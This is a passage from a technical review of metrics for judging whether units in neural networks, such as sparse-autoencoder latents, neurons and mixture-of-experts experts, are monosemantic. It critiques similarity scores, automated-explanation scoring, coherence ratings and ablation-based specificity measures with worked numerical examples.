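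*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* uses the same fact to set a baseline for the score. A unit with the same activation on every image scores the average similarity of two random images, which is about 0.01 for DINOv2. Any dense unit therefore scores roughly 0.01, whatever its strongest activations have in common. CLIP's neurons may still be badly mixed, and the one Pach and colleagues illustrate responds to objects as varied as mobile phones and rulers, but the score doesn't measure how mixed they are. A fairer comparison would keep only each neuron's largest activations, as many as a typical latent has, and set the rest to zero. The neurons are also coordinates of the residual stream or of the final projection, so they are as easy to beat as those in Fereidouni and colleagues' study.

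### The user study

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images, each containing the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit, and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of sets, from 71 people in total, and used the majority answer.

In the published version, the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The preprint's text gives lower figures (79.0%, 55.7% and 93.5%), but the table in its appendix ranges from 56% to 100%, as in the published version. The overall figure is calculated as if every difference between 0 and 0.9 were equally common. Based on the counts in that table, people agreed with the score on about 81% of the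 pairs they saw.

With 126 pairs in the closest group, 56.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so a difference of less than 0.1 between two units means little. Many pairs of latents differ by less than that, since the average score in most of the SAEs for CLIP's later layers is around 0.2.

The study showed people images from ImageNet's training set but computed the scores on its validation set, so the agreement between people's judgments and the scores does not depend on using the same images. However, the study asked people about similarity. Their answers show that similarity as measured by DINOv2 matches human judgments, but not that a unit activated by dissimilar images has several meanings. The study also did not examine images that activate a unit weakly.

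### The choice of encoder

The score also depends on which encoder supplies the vectors. When an encoder's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, the images that activate any unit look similar to one another. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński measured the average cosine similarity between images in three encoders. It was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order.

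Much of this inflation is easy to remove. If $\bar s$ is the average similarity of two random images, the adjusted score

$$\frac{\text{MS} - \bar s}{1 - \bar s}$$

is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for one whose images are identical. The preprint gives averages for the same SAE with two encoders, and the scores of the dense neurons supply $\bar s$. For the last layer of CLIP, the latents average 0.23 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.62 with a smaller CLIP model. After adjustment these become 0.22 and 0.27. In an earlier layer, 0.05 and 0.55 become 0.04 and 0.13, so some difference remains.

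The choice of encoder seems to affect the level of the scores more than their order. On the pairs in the user study, scores based on CLIP matched people's judgments about as often as scores based on DINOv2.

For an expert in a mixture-of-experts layer, the equivalent is a cohesion score, the average similarity of the tokens the router sends to it. The choice of vector matters even more here, because a router usually picks experts by comparing the token's current vector with a learned direction for each expert. The tokens that reach one expert therefore already have similar vectors, and measuring cohesion on those vectors would largely confirm that the router works. A better test uses vectors from a separate encoder, takes random tokens as the baseline, and weights each token by what the expert contributes to the residual stream, for the reason Herbst and colleagues gave.

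### Comparing sets of active latents

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the external encoder altogether. Their Tversky score, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, describes each image by the set of latents active on it, where a latent counts as active above its own mean activation in training. For two images with sets $B_i$ and $B_j$, the similarity is

$$T(B_i, B_j) = \frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cap B_j| + \alpha\,|B_i \setminus B_j| + \beta\,|B_j \setminus B_i|}$$

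The second and third terms in the denominator count the latents active on only one of the images. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which makes the ratio intersection over union. A latent's score is the average of this ratio over up to 1,000 random pairs of images from its firing set.

Suppose a latent for wings fires on two photographs. The first also activates latents for beaks, feathers and sky, and the second also activates latents for beaks, feathers and branches. The photographs share three of the five latents active in either, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If the second photograph instead activated latents for wings, keyboards, desks and cables, they would share only the wings latent out of seven, and their similarity would be 1/7, or about 0.14.

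The similarity is never zero, because any two images in a latent's firing set share at least that latent. If every image activates $K$ latents, the minimum is $1/(2K-1)$, which is 0.053 for $K = 10$ but only 0.008 for $K = 64$. This difference is large compared with the actual scores, since one of the SAEs, with $K = 32$, averages 0.084. Filus and Pokuciński report that SAEs with exactly 10 active latents per image score much higher than those that allow more. The higher minimum could explain part of that result.

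They also report that the 0.084 average stays the same to three decimal places whether they sample 50 or 5,000 pairs per latent. This suggests that 50 pairs are enough for comparing SAEs. But errors in individual latents cancel out in the average, so 50 pairs may still be too few for any one latent.

The two scores mostly agree where the encoder is least biased. The rank correlation between them exceeded 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3. For CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90, and the two scores rank some latents differently. The Tversky score still relies on outside assumptions, because it measures similarity with the SAE under evaluation instead of the encoder. If several latents fire on nearly every image, all pairs of images will look more alike. Filus and Pokuciński suggest using the variance of the images' vectors to check for such cases. They consider the score best suited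 to natural images, in which concepts tend to appear in typical surroundings.

### Abstract concepts

Some concepts have no typical context. Fire engines, strawberries and stop signs are all red, but they have little else in common. Similarly, negation can occur in a sentence about any subject. A latent that detects such a concept perfectly will fire on dissimilar inputs.

The effect can be larger than the effect of a second meaning. In the invented cases below, two images of the same kind of object have a similarity of 0.6, two images of different kinds of red object have 0.04, and two unrelated images have 0.01.

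| Latent | Meanings | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on koalas | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fires equally on koalas and ice hockey | 2 | 0.31 |
| Fires equally on ten kinds of red object | 1 | 0.10 |
| Fires equally on every image | None | 0.01 |

The latent with two meanings scores three times as high as the one for red.

Results on real latents also suggest that the score favors narrow concepts. In the preprint, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of species, with nested dictionaries sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data. The average score rose from 0.06 for the 3 latents in the innermost dictionary to 0.24 for those added last, and the later latents tended to respond to more closely related species. They conclude that the last group contains the most specialized units. A latent for a whole phylum might be just as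 faithful to one concept, but the images that activate it would vary more.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* uses this tendency to test hierarchies of latents. It arranges latents into parents and children, such as "tennis" and "tennis racket", and counts a pair as correctly ordered if the child has the higher MonoSemanticity score. A low score then means that a latent is abstract. But the study also uses the score to check whether a latent is coherent at all, and the score alone can't distinguish an abstract latent from an incoherent one. The study concludes that one type of SAE has abstract latents because their scores are close to the random baseline, but it says that another type's latents, which also score close to the baseline, are either more abstract than their parents or have no clear interpretation.

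Pach and colleagues partly answer this with their definition of monosemanticity, which is the similarity of the inputs that strongly activate a unit. They treat greater similarity as a sign of a narrower focus. By that definition, the latent for red is less monosemantic than the one for koalas. The definition is consistent, but it is not what most people mean by a unit with one meaning, and it affects which SAEs look best. When Pach and colleagues reduced the number of active latents per image from 50 to 1, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.37, while the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 75% to 31%. With one active latent per image, an SAE can only sort images into groups, so it cannot represent a photograph as both red and a fire engine.

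A high score based on many images is therefore good evidence that a unit's strong activations have a single narrow meaning. A low score is much weaker evidence of several meanings, because a unit that represents one abstract concept or has dense activations could also score low.

### Similarity in the unit's own terms

A better reply to the objection is to compare inputs only in the respects that matter to the unit. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, does this for neurons in feed-forward blocks. Such a neuron multiplies each coordinate of its input vector $h$ by a weight and adds up the results. Foote stops before the addition and keeps the products as a vector, the neuron embedding:

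$$e = h \odot w = (h_1 w_1,\, h_2 w_2,\, \dots)$$

Suppose the first coordinate of $h$ represents redness and the other two represent kinds of object. A fire engine is (2, 3, 0) and a strawberry is (2, 0, 3), so their cosine similarity is 0.31. A neuron for red has weights (1, 0, 0). Both neuron embeddings are then (2, 0, 0), so their similarity is 1 and the abstract concept gets a perfect score.

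Foote applied the method to GPT-2 Small. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 texts that produced at least 75% of its maximum activation, measured the distance between their embeddings (1 minus the cosine similarity), and merged the texts into clusters until the clusters were more than 0.5 apart. The number of clusters is a rough count of the neuron's meanings. Clustering these embeddings instead of the input vectors themselves reduced the typical distance within a cluster from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73.

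Counting clusters can reveal a second meaning that barely changes the average distance. One neuron's main behaviour was almost 50 times as common as its other one. With the typical distances above, the rare behaviour would raise the mean distance only from 0.21 to 0.23, but it still forms its own cluster. The count can also be too high. Another neuron had six clusters, but two of them were about numbers of events, which most people wouldn't call unrelated concepts.

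Foote argues that using the model's own vectors and weights reduces the risk of imposing outside structure, but the choice of coordinates is still arbitrary. Take a neuron with weights (1, 1) and two inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 2). The embeddings are (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a similarity of 0, which suggests two meanings. If the inputs and weights are rotated together by 45 degrees, the neuron's activations stay the same, but both embeddings become (0, 2), with a similarity of 1. The residual stream has no natural axes, so in principle the number of clusters depends on the coordinates in which the model is written. The tighter clusters in GPT-2 Small suggest that its actual coordinates are informative, but repeating the count in randomly rotated coordinates would show how much it depends on them.

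Foote also trained an SAE on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, adding a penalty when a latent's neuron embeddings differed from one another. The typical latent then fired on 32 test images instead of 7, yet the mean distance between its embeddings fell from 0.21 to 0.08. Foote tentatively suggests that the latents had come to represent single, broader features. If so, a unit can be both broad and coherent by this measure. But the training rewarded similar embeddings, so the lower distance was expected. The SAE's reconstructions also got worse. Using them lowered the network's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points without the penalty.

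### Finding the intruder

Another approach lets a judge work out what the inputs have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use intruder detection, in which a person or a language model sees several inputs that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. A judge who notices that four pictures contain something red can find the intruder even if the objects are all different. The score is the share of correct answers.

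This handles abstract concepts better than an average similarity does, but it is lenient towards mixed units. Suppose that a latent has two equally common meanings and the judge sees four inputs that activate it and one unrelated intruder. The four have the same meaning in 1/8 of trials, split three to one in 1/2, and split two to two in 3/8. The intruder is obvious in the first case. In the second, there are two odd ones out, so the judge is right half the time. In the third, the intruder is the only input without a partner. A perfect judge would score

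$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{8} \times 1 = 0.75$$

Guessing would score 0.20, so a latent with two unrelated meanings gets most of the way to a perfect score.

Intruder detection can also lower a unit's score for inputs it misses, which don't affect the MonoSemanticity score if the unit doesn't fire on them at all. Unit U doesn't fire on 900 passages, 170 of which are about law. If we choose intruders at random from the 900, nearly one in five will be a law passage, and a judge who has correctly identified the unit's topic as law will have no reason to pick that passage as the intruder.

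## Agreement between a unit and its automated explanation

Explanation scores depend on describing in words what a unit's inputs have in common, whereas a judge picking out an intruder only needs some idea of it. One language model, the explainer, reads texts that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description, such as "court rulings". Another, the judge, reads only the description and predicts how the unit will respond to new texts. The explainer proposes the concept, so nobody has to label concepts in advance.

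Zhang and Wang express the score as a gain over guessing. If $y(z)$ is the unit's actual response to a new text $z$, $p_e(z)$ is the judge's prediction from the explanation $e$, and $s$ grades a prediction, the gain is

$$P(e) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z),\, y(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z),\, y(z))\big]$$

where $p_0$ is an uninformed prediction. The methods differ mainly in what the judge has to predict.

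### Simulation

Bills and colleagues (2023) established the approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to Zhang and Wang, Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 five strongly activating excerpts of 64 tokens each, with the neuron's activation on every token. They first set negative activations to zero, then scaled and rounded the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a description of the neuron. Then, given only the description and some test excerpts, it predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. This prediction step is called simulation, and the explanation's score is the Pearson correlation between simulated and actual activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had explanations that scored 0.8 or more.

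Bills and colleagues checked the correlation against a test that takes more compute, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model was running. A score of 1 means the model's output stayed the same, and 0 means the simulation did no better than fixing the neuron's activation at its average. They concluded that correlation was a reasonable substitute for this test.

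The scale from 0 to 10 hides differences between smaller activations when a unit has outliers. If one token activates a neuron at 100 and all the others stay below 15, activations of 14 and 6 both round to 1, so distinguishing them doesn't improve the judge's score.

Gao and colleagues (2024) objected that simulation also favours overly broad descriptions. Their example is a latent that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scores well. This is probably because a handful of random excerpts will rarely contain "stop" without "don't" or "can't" before it, so the description's false positives rarely lower its score.

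### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically interpreting millions of features in large language models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the token-by-token predictions with yes-or-no questions. In their detection test, the judge reads a whole text and decides whether it activates the latent. The test set mixes random texts that don't activate the latent with texts that activate it at every level of strength.

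In fuzzing, the judge sees activating texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the right tokens are marked. Each latent gets 70 texts, seven from each tenth of its activations, and two of every seven have marks in the wrong places. Fuzzing can expose a description that gives the right topic but the wrong trigger. If a latent fires on the closing brackets of legal citations, the description "legal text" may do well in detection, but the judge can't use it to tell whether a bracket or a noun should be marked.

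Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million latents at about \$1,300, against about \$200,000 for earlier methods with commercial models. The combined detection and fuzzing score has a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the two share a little over a third of their variance. This agreement is useful across many latents, but the scores can still differ considerably for any particular one.

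### One accurate description, two meanings

Suppose that the 80 law passages that activate unit U are exactly the court rulings in the collection, and the 20 sport passages are exactly the reports of penalty shoot-outs. A faultless judge reads a description of U and predicts its response to each of the 1,000 passages. We can score detection by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on the passages that activate U and its accuracy on those that don't.

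| Description of U | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Law" | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| "Law or sport" | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| "Court rulings" | 0.985 | 0.90 |
| "Court rulings and, more weakly, penalty shoot-outs" | 1 | 1 |

The last description gets a perfect score even though it names two unrelated things. "Law or sport" also names two things but scores worst, because U does not fire on 400 of the 500 passages that description covers. The scores depend on how well a description matches the passages on which U fires, regardless of how many concepts it needs.

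Leaving out the second meaning may not lower the correlation much either. "Court rulings" misses a fifth of the firing set, but its correlation is still 0.985 because shoot-outs activate U weakly. Anyone who read only that figure would probably conclude that U detects nothing but court rulings. Detection is more sensitive here because it counts passages regardless of how strongly they activate U.

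Zhang and Wang argue that explanation scores alone do not support claims of monosemanticity, because a latent with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a latent with one if the description lists all five. They consider a positive gain over guessing to be relevant evidence but not proof of one meaning. A low score is also ambiguous, because the explainer may have missed the pattern or the concept may have no short name.

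### Ranking three examples

Zhang and Wang wanted a test that always includes both strong and weak activations. A random sample may contain no examples that activate a latent with rare triggers, such as their hypothetical latent for Socrates and Los Angeles. If a latent fires on nearly everything, the sample may contain no text that leaves it inactive.

Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) sorts sequences of 16 tokens by how strongly they activate the latent. The explainer reads the top 20 without seeing the activation values. DAME then forms high-, middle- and low-activation groups of 20 from the remaining sequences. For each question, the judge sees one sequence from each group, with its most active token highlighted, and ranks the three by activation. The score is the share of 20 questions on which the judge gets the whole order right. Three sequences have six possible orders,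 so random guessing would score about 17% on average.

To test DAME, Zhang and Wang made 80 synthetic features and compared a correct explanation of each with one that swapped the high and middle activations. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80. Bills and colleagues' method, which predicts binned magnitudes, did so for 67. Yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22, which is unsurprising because both explanations cover exactly the same firing inputs. The test shows that DAME is sensitive to activation strength, but it doesn't measure how many meanings a feature has.

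A score that is sensitive to firing strength can favour a mixed unit over a pure one. U fires on 100 passages, and the explainer takes 20 of the court rulings. The high and middle groups then contain only rulings, and the low group contains the 20 shoot-outs. A judge who has read "court rulings" always puts the shoot-out last and guesses the order of the other two, so U scores 1/2. A unit that fires only on 100 court rulings, at strengths that vary for no obvious reason, scores 1/6, because all three examples are rulings and the judge must guess the whole order. The gap would close if the low group contained passages on which the unit is silent, which the method allows but does not require.

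DAME also leaves out rare latents. It only tests a latent that has at least 80 activating sequences. The typical search covers 50 batches of 32, or 1,600 sequences, so the latent has to fire in at least 5% of them. The Socrates and Los Angeles latent would fire in two or three, so DAME would not test it.

Zhang and Wang applied DAME to over 600 SAEs and more than 28,000 latents. They ranked the latents in each SAE by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation:

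$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three latents are active at 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dominance affects which latents the researchers sample but not the score of any latent. Accuracy on the orders was 61.8% for the quarter with the largest shares and 64.1% for the rest. It was lower for that quarter in 65% of the SAEs, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the seven SAE designs.

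A gap of 2.3 percentage points is too small to judge a single latent. With 20 questions, the measured score of a latent whose true score is 62% has a standard error of about 11 points. The absolute scores may also be too high. The step-by-step method lists the examples from strongest to weakest and doesn't mention shuffling them. If the judge saw them in that order, a tendency to answer "1, 2, 3" would raise every score. That tendency couldn't explain the result on the 80 synthetic features, where both explanations are tested on the same questions.

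Zhang and Wang interpret the gap as a sign that dominant latents are less monosemantic. Better evidence for this comes from another of their experiments, which used no language model. They trained 105 SAEs on synthetic data with 128 known concepts and measured how much more strongly each latent correlated with its best-matching concept than with its second-best. This margin was significantly smaller for the dominant latents in 71 of the 105 SAEs.

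### Limiting the length of a description

The simplest way to keep a description from listing several meanings is to limit its length. Zhang and Wang ask for one sentence of at most 15 words, and their software stops the explainer after 40 tokens. "Court rulings and penalty shoot-outs" is only five words, so a 15-word limit prevents long lists but not pairs. A stricter limit would penalize single concepts that take many words to define, such as "the second of two nouns joined by a conjunction".

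The explainer doesn't seem to have kept to the length limit, since explanations in Zhang and Wang's analysis averaged between 22 and 24 words in every group of latents. Length had little to do with the score. Among dominant latents, high-scoring explanations averaged 22.3 words and low-scoring ones 23.9.

### Several descriptions per unit

The opposite remedy is to let a unit have several descriptions and compare them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

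1. Sample 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by the unit's mean activation.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence encoder, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster, and ask for a description of what they share.
4. Turn the five descriptions into vectors and average the cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs.

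A low average similarity between the cluster descriptions suggests that the unit has several meanings. Suppose that two descriptions of the same concept have a similarity of 0.8 and two descriptions of different concepts have 0.2. A unit with one meaning then scores 0.80. If four clusters are about court rulings and one is about shoot-outs, six of the ten pairs match, so the unit scores 0.56. A unit with five unrelated clusters scores 0.20. The number of clusters is always five, but this is not a problem if a unit with one meaning gets five similar descriptions.

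OpenAI's researchers had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but its PRISM descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

The score compares descriptions with one another, though, and not with the unit, so it can be too low or too high. A latent for negation might have one cluster of contracts and another of recipes, and an explainer that mentions these settings would make the latent seem to have two meanings. Kopf and colleagues observed that their explainer tended to add context that a human annotator left out. Vague descriptions have the opposite effect, since five versions of "common words in sentences" are very similar. Smaller explainers produced generic descriptions of this kind, so using one could make units look more monosemantic.

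For this reason, each description also needs to be tested against the unit. Kopf and colleagues have a language model write new texts that fit a description, then use AUROC to measure how well the unit's activations separate these texts from ordinary ones. They ran this test on neurons in GPT-2 XL.

| Descriptions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One description per neuron, by the method of Bills and colleagues | 0.64 |
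| Five PRISM descriptions, best one | 0.85 |
| Five PRISM descriptions, average | 0.65 |
| Five descriptions from other neurons, best one | 0.65 |
| Five descriptions from other neurons, average | 0.52 |

PRISM's 0.85 is the score of the best of five descriptions. The best of five irrelevant descriptions scores 0.65, so 0.85 is not directly comparable with 0.64. PRISM still beats this random baseline by 0.20, which is a real improvement. But its five descriptions average 0.65, so many of them predict the unit's activations poorly and are weak evidence of separate meanings.

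GemmaScope latents show why both tests matter. Their descriptions were the most similar to one another in every layer tested, so the PRISM score ranks them as the most monosemantic units in the study. Yet their average AUROC was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Part of the shortfall may arise because a latent is often inactive on both texts being compared, and the published formula gives no credit for ties. Even so, five similar descriptions can't establish that a latent has one meaning if they fail to predict when it activates.

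To compare the automatic scores with human judgement, one co-author described the clusters for six units without seeing the model's descriptions, and rated how varied the clusters were. The ratings correlated highly with the scores, but six units and one rater are not enough to calibrate the score.

### Four scores instead of one

*FADE* (Puri and colleagues, 2025) grades a single description for clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) applies the same scores and explains how to compute them. A judge rates existing texts 0, 1 or 2 for how well they match the description, and the method discards those rated 1.

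Responsiveness measures how strongly a unit activates on texts that match its explanation. Purity measures how far the texts that activate the unit most strongly are ones that match. It is calculated as average precision, which ranks the texts by activation and averages the precision at the rank of each matching text. Because this measure depends on the order of the texts, it differs from purity defined as the share of matching texts among those on which the unit fires.

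Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the unit more than random texts do. The comparison uses a Gini index, which in classification usually means twice the AUROC minus 1, not the inequality of a unit's activations. Faithfulness is a causal score. Researchers steer the unit while the model that contains it generates text, and a judge rates that text.

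Separate scores help diagnose a bad description. Suppose half of U's court rulings are murder appeals, and the explainer writes "murder appeals". Responsiveness would be 0.96 if we computed it the same way as clarity, because murder appeals activate U as strongly as anything does. Purity would be 0.50, because half of the most strongly activating passages are other rulings. High responsiveness with low purity shows that the description is too narrow or that the unit has another meaning. Puri and colleagues found that methods relying on a single score, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

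The four scores still don't measure how many meanings a unit has. The description "court rulings" scores 1 on both responsiveness and purity because every ruling activates U more strongly than any shoot-out. If U responded equally to both, purity would fall to 0.80. A description that names both rulings and shoot-outs scores 1 on both measures, whether or not U responds to them equally. Discarding the texts rated 1 makes high scores even easier to get, since borderline texts are the most likely to show that a description is slightly wrong.

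### Rating coherence from 1 to 5

A language model can also rate coherence directly, by judging whether the parts of a unit's description belong together. For monosemanticity, this is more useful than grading only how well the description fits the unit's activating texts, as some rubrics do. Templeton and colleagues (2024), for example, had Claude 3 rate that fit by choosing between "highly relevant", "somewhat relevant" and "not relevant".

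In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) study directions in CLIP's attention heads, which they find from the model's weights. They approximate each direction by a weighted sum of concepts from a large vocabulary, then ask GPT-5-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how well the concepts belong together. A 1 means they are unrelated, such as "vintage toaster" and "hiking", and a 5 means they clearly belong together, such as "cat" and "feline fur". The rating would also work for neurons, experts, latents or any other unit with a list of concepts.

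By this standard, "court rulings" and "penalty shoot-outs" should get a low rating, however well they predict U. A judge can also recognize an abstract theme that a similarity score would miss. For example, one direction's list contains "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which share the obvious theme of pairs even though photographs of them would have little in common.

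However, the rating applies to the list, and researchers can make a list more coherent without changing the unit. Gentile and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the concepts. Choosing those most similar to the direction gave coherent lists that reconstructed it poorly, because they covered only a narrow part of its content. Choosing each new concept to fill in what was missing gave better reconstructions but less coherent lists. The third, their own method, adds a bonus for concepts that resemble those already chosen, and the size of the bonus controls the balance between coherence and reconstruction quality.

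A coherence rating of 5 means little if the list of concepts omits half of what the unit represents, so Gentile and colleagues also report fidelity, the cosine similarity between the direction and its reconstruction. Even with 50 concepts, none of the three methods reconstructed every direction perfectly. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the remainder is partly noise, but it could also include meanings missing from the vocabulary.

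### Explaining whole experts

Herbst and colleagues apply the pipeline to experts in mixture-of-experts models. To find texts on which an expert is active, they rank texts by the expert's largest contribution to the residual stream at any token. This favors brief spikes, so a text with contributions of 0.1, 0.2 and 5 ranks above one with a steady contribution of 2. Summing the activations of the expert's neurons would be a poor alternative, because a large sum need not produce a large output.

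The explainer reads an expert's 20 highest-scoring texts and the three output tokens the expert promotes most at each peak, then writes one sentence about the expert's role. The judge receives ten texts on which the expert was active and ten on which other experts in the same layer were active, and decides which fit the description. Herbst and colleagues did this for every expert in 14 layers, spread over three models. Most experts had an F1 above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the sparsest routing, often exceeded 0.9.

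For example, a judge who accepts eight of the ten active texts and two of the ten others gets an F1 of 0.8. Accepting all 20 would give 0.67, so 0.8 is a clear but moderate improvement. The test may be harder than one using random texts that don't activate the expert, because each negative text here activated another expert in the same layer.

The labels are often more specific than a subject area. One expert promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, and another continues phrases after words such as "and" and "or". Other labels make it hard to count an expert's meanings, though the F1 score is the same however we count them. "Patent/Legal citations" could describe one kind of document or two, and "Chemical & Biological suffixes" might be one concept about word endings or two subjects.

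Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict what experts contribute to the output. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, they had a language model write 20 prompts with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word.

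On prompts written for other experts, the router passed over the expert in 80% of cases. This is less than the 87.5% expected for an expert chosen at random, since OLMoE's router picks only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token. The evidence for the labels comes instead from the matching prompts, on which the router consistently selected the right expert. This supports the claim that an expert does what its label describes, but the prompts were written from the label, so they can't show what else the expert does.

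### Errors by the explainer and the judge

An explanation score depends on two language models, the explainer and the judge, as well as on the unit. Suppose the explainer describes U perfectly, but the judge misclassifies 10% of the passages that activate U and 10% of those that don't. Balanced accuracy is then 0.90. A faultless judge given the incomplete description "court rulings" would get the same score, because it would miss every shoot-out. The score alone therefore can't be used to determine whether the judge made errors or the description left out a meaning.

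The score depends just as much on the explainer. Puri and colleagues got better descriptions from larger explainers and from prompts with more examples. A unit's score can therefore rise as explainers improve, even if the unit hasn't changed, and scores from studies with different explainers are not comparable. Explanations drawn only from top-activating examples add a further error because they omit any trigger missing from those examples.

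Herbst and colleagues used one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, both to write explanations and to evaluate them. Zhang and Wang did the same with Mistral-7B-Instruct for their main results. This could raise the score, because a model may interpret its own vague wording more accurately than another reader would. The model may also miss the same things in both roles.

Zhang and Wang checked this on six SAEs, using Mistral and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as both explainers and judges, in every combination. Dominant latents still scored lower on average. Zhang and Wang expect comparisons between groups of latents to depend less on the choice of judge than absolute scores do. A single latent can be checked more directly by repeating the scoring with another judge, which shows how much judges differ, and with descriptions of other latents, which shows how an irrelevant description scores. Networks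 with random weights provide another baseline.

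## Specificity of interventions on a unit

A description can predict a unit's activations perfectly even if the rest of the network never uses the unit. To find out what a unit does, researchers have to change its activation while the network runs and measure how the output changes. If changing unit U affects only how the network handles law, then U is monosemantic in the causal sense, regardless of which inputs activate it.

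### Removal, damping and amplification

The simplest intervention is removal, or ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero. Damping multiplies the activation by a number between 0 and 1, and amplification, usually called steering, raises it. For an SAE latent, all three amount to moving the layer's activation vector along the latent's direction. If the latent's activation changes from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the new vector is

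$$a' = a + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

Some researchers instead decode the edited latents and replace the model's activations with the whole reconstruction. The SAE's reconstruction error then also changes the output, so the right baseline is the model run with an unedited reconstruction, not the original model.

Removing a unit tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while amplifying the unit tests whether it can produce that behaviour. If two identical latents detect legal text, removing one might change nothing, but amplifying either might produce legal text.

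A specificity score compares how much an intervention changes the target behaviour with how much it changes the other things the researchers chose to measure, such as accuracy on a few other topics or the quality of ordinary text. Side effects they didn't measure don't lower the score.

### The expert removal score

In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that can hold thousands of experts efficiently. They added it to two image models, CLIP and DINO, and trained these to classify ImageNet photographs. When the layer had only 32 experts, some seemed to mix unrelated classes, such as one that processed alligators, limousines and a quilt. They treat such impressions as hypotheses, because processing similar images doesn't show that an expert helps classify them. So they removed each expert in turn by setting its weights to zero and measured the network's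 accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes.

If accuracy on class $c$ is $y_c$ before the removal of expert $n$ and $\hat y_c^{(n)}$ after it, the relative loss is

$$d_c^{(n)} = \frac{y_c - \hat y_c^{(n)}}{y_c}$$

The score is the distance between the list of 1,000 losses and a list $e^{(n)}$ that has a 1 for the worst-hit class and 0 everywhere else:

$$p^{(n)} = \big\lVert d^{(n)} - e^{(n)} \big\rVert_2$$

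A score of 0 means that removing the expert destroys accuracy on one class and leaves the other 999 unchanged. Oldfield and colleagues call the score class-level polysemanticity, so lower is better. In both models, the average score fell steadily as they increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,024, whether the new layer was the last or second-to-last.

The formula gives odd results when an expert has little effect. If removing the expert changes nothing, every loss is 0 and the distance is 1, the same as if removing it had reduced accuracy on two classes to zero. Oldfield and colleagues leave experts with no effect out of the average, but this doesn't fix the scores of experts with weak effects. If removing an expert lowers accuracy on one class by 2% and affects nothing else, the expert is perfectly specific, yet its distance is 0.98.

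An expert whose removal wipes out $k$ classes scores $\sqrt{k-1}$, which makes the trend harder to interpret. If 32 experts shared the classes equally and each was essential to its share, removing one would wipe out about 31 classes and the score would be about 5.5. Adding experts could bring this down to 1 merely by making each expert less important. A score near 0 would be much better evidence of specificity, because it requires an expert to be essential to one class and nearly irrelevant to the rest. Oldfield and colleagues also plot the losses class by class, and the damage falls on fewer classes when there are more experts, which supports their conclusion without relying on the formula.

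Now suppose that removing unit U costs 30% of the network's accuracy on law and 5% of its accuracy on sport. The score is

$$\sqrt{(1 - 0.30)^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.70$$

This looks poor, although 86% of the damage (0.30 of 0.35) is to law. The table compares the distance with this share and with a simple difference, which is the loss on the worst-hit topic minus the average loss on the other three.

| Loss caused by removing the unit | Distance (0 is best) | Difference (1 is best) | Share of damage on worst-hit topic |
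|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | Undefined |
| Law 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Law 100%, sport 100% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Law 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Law 30%, sport 5% | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Law 60%, sport 50% | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

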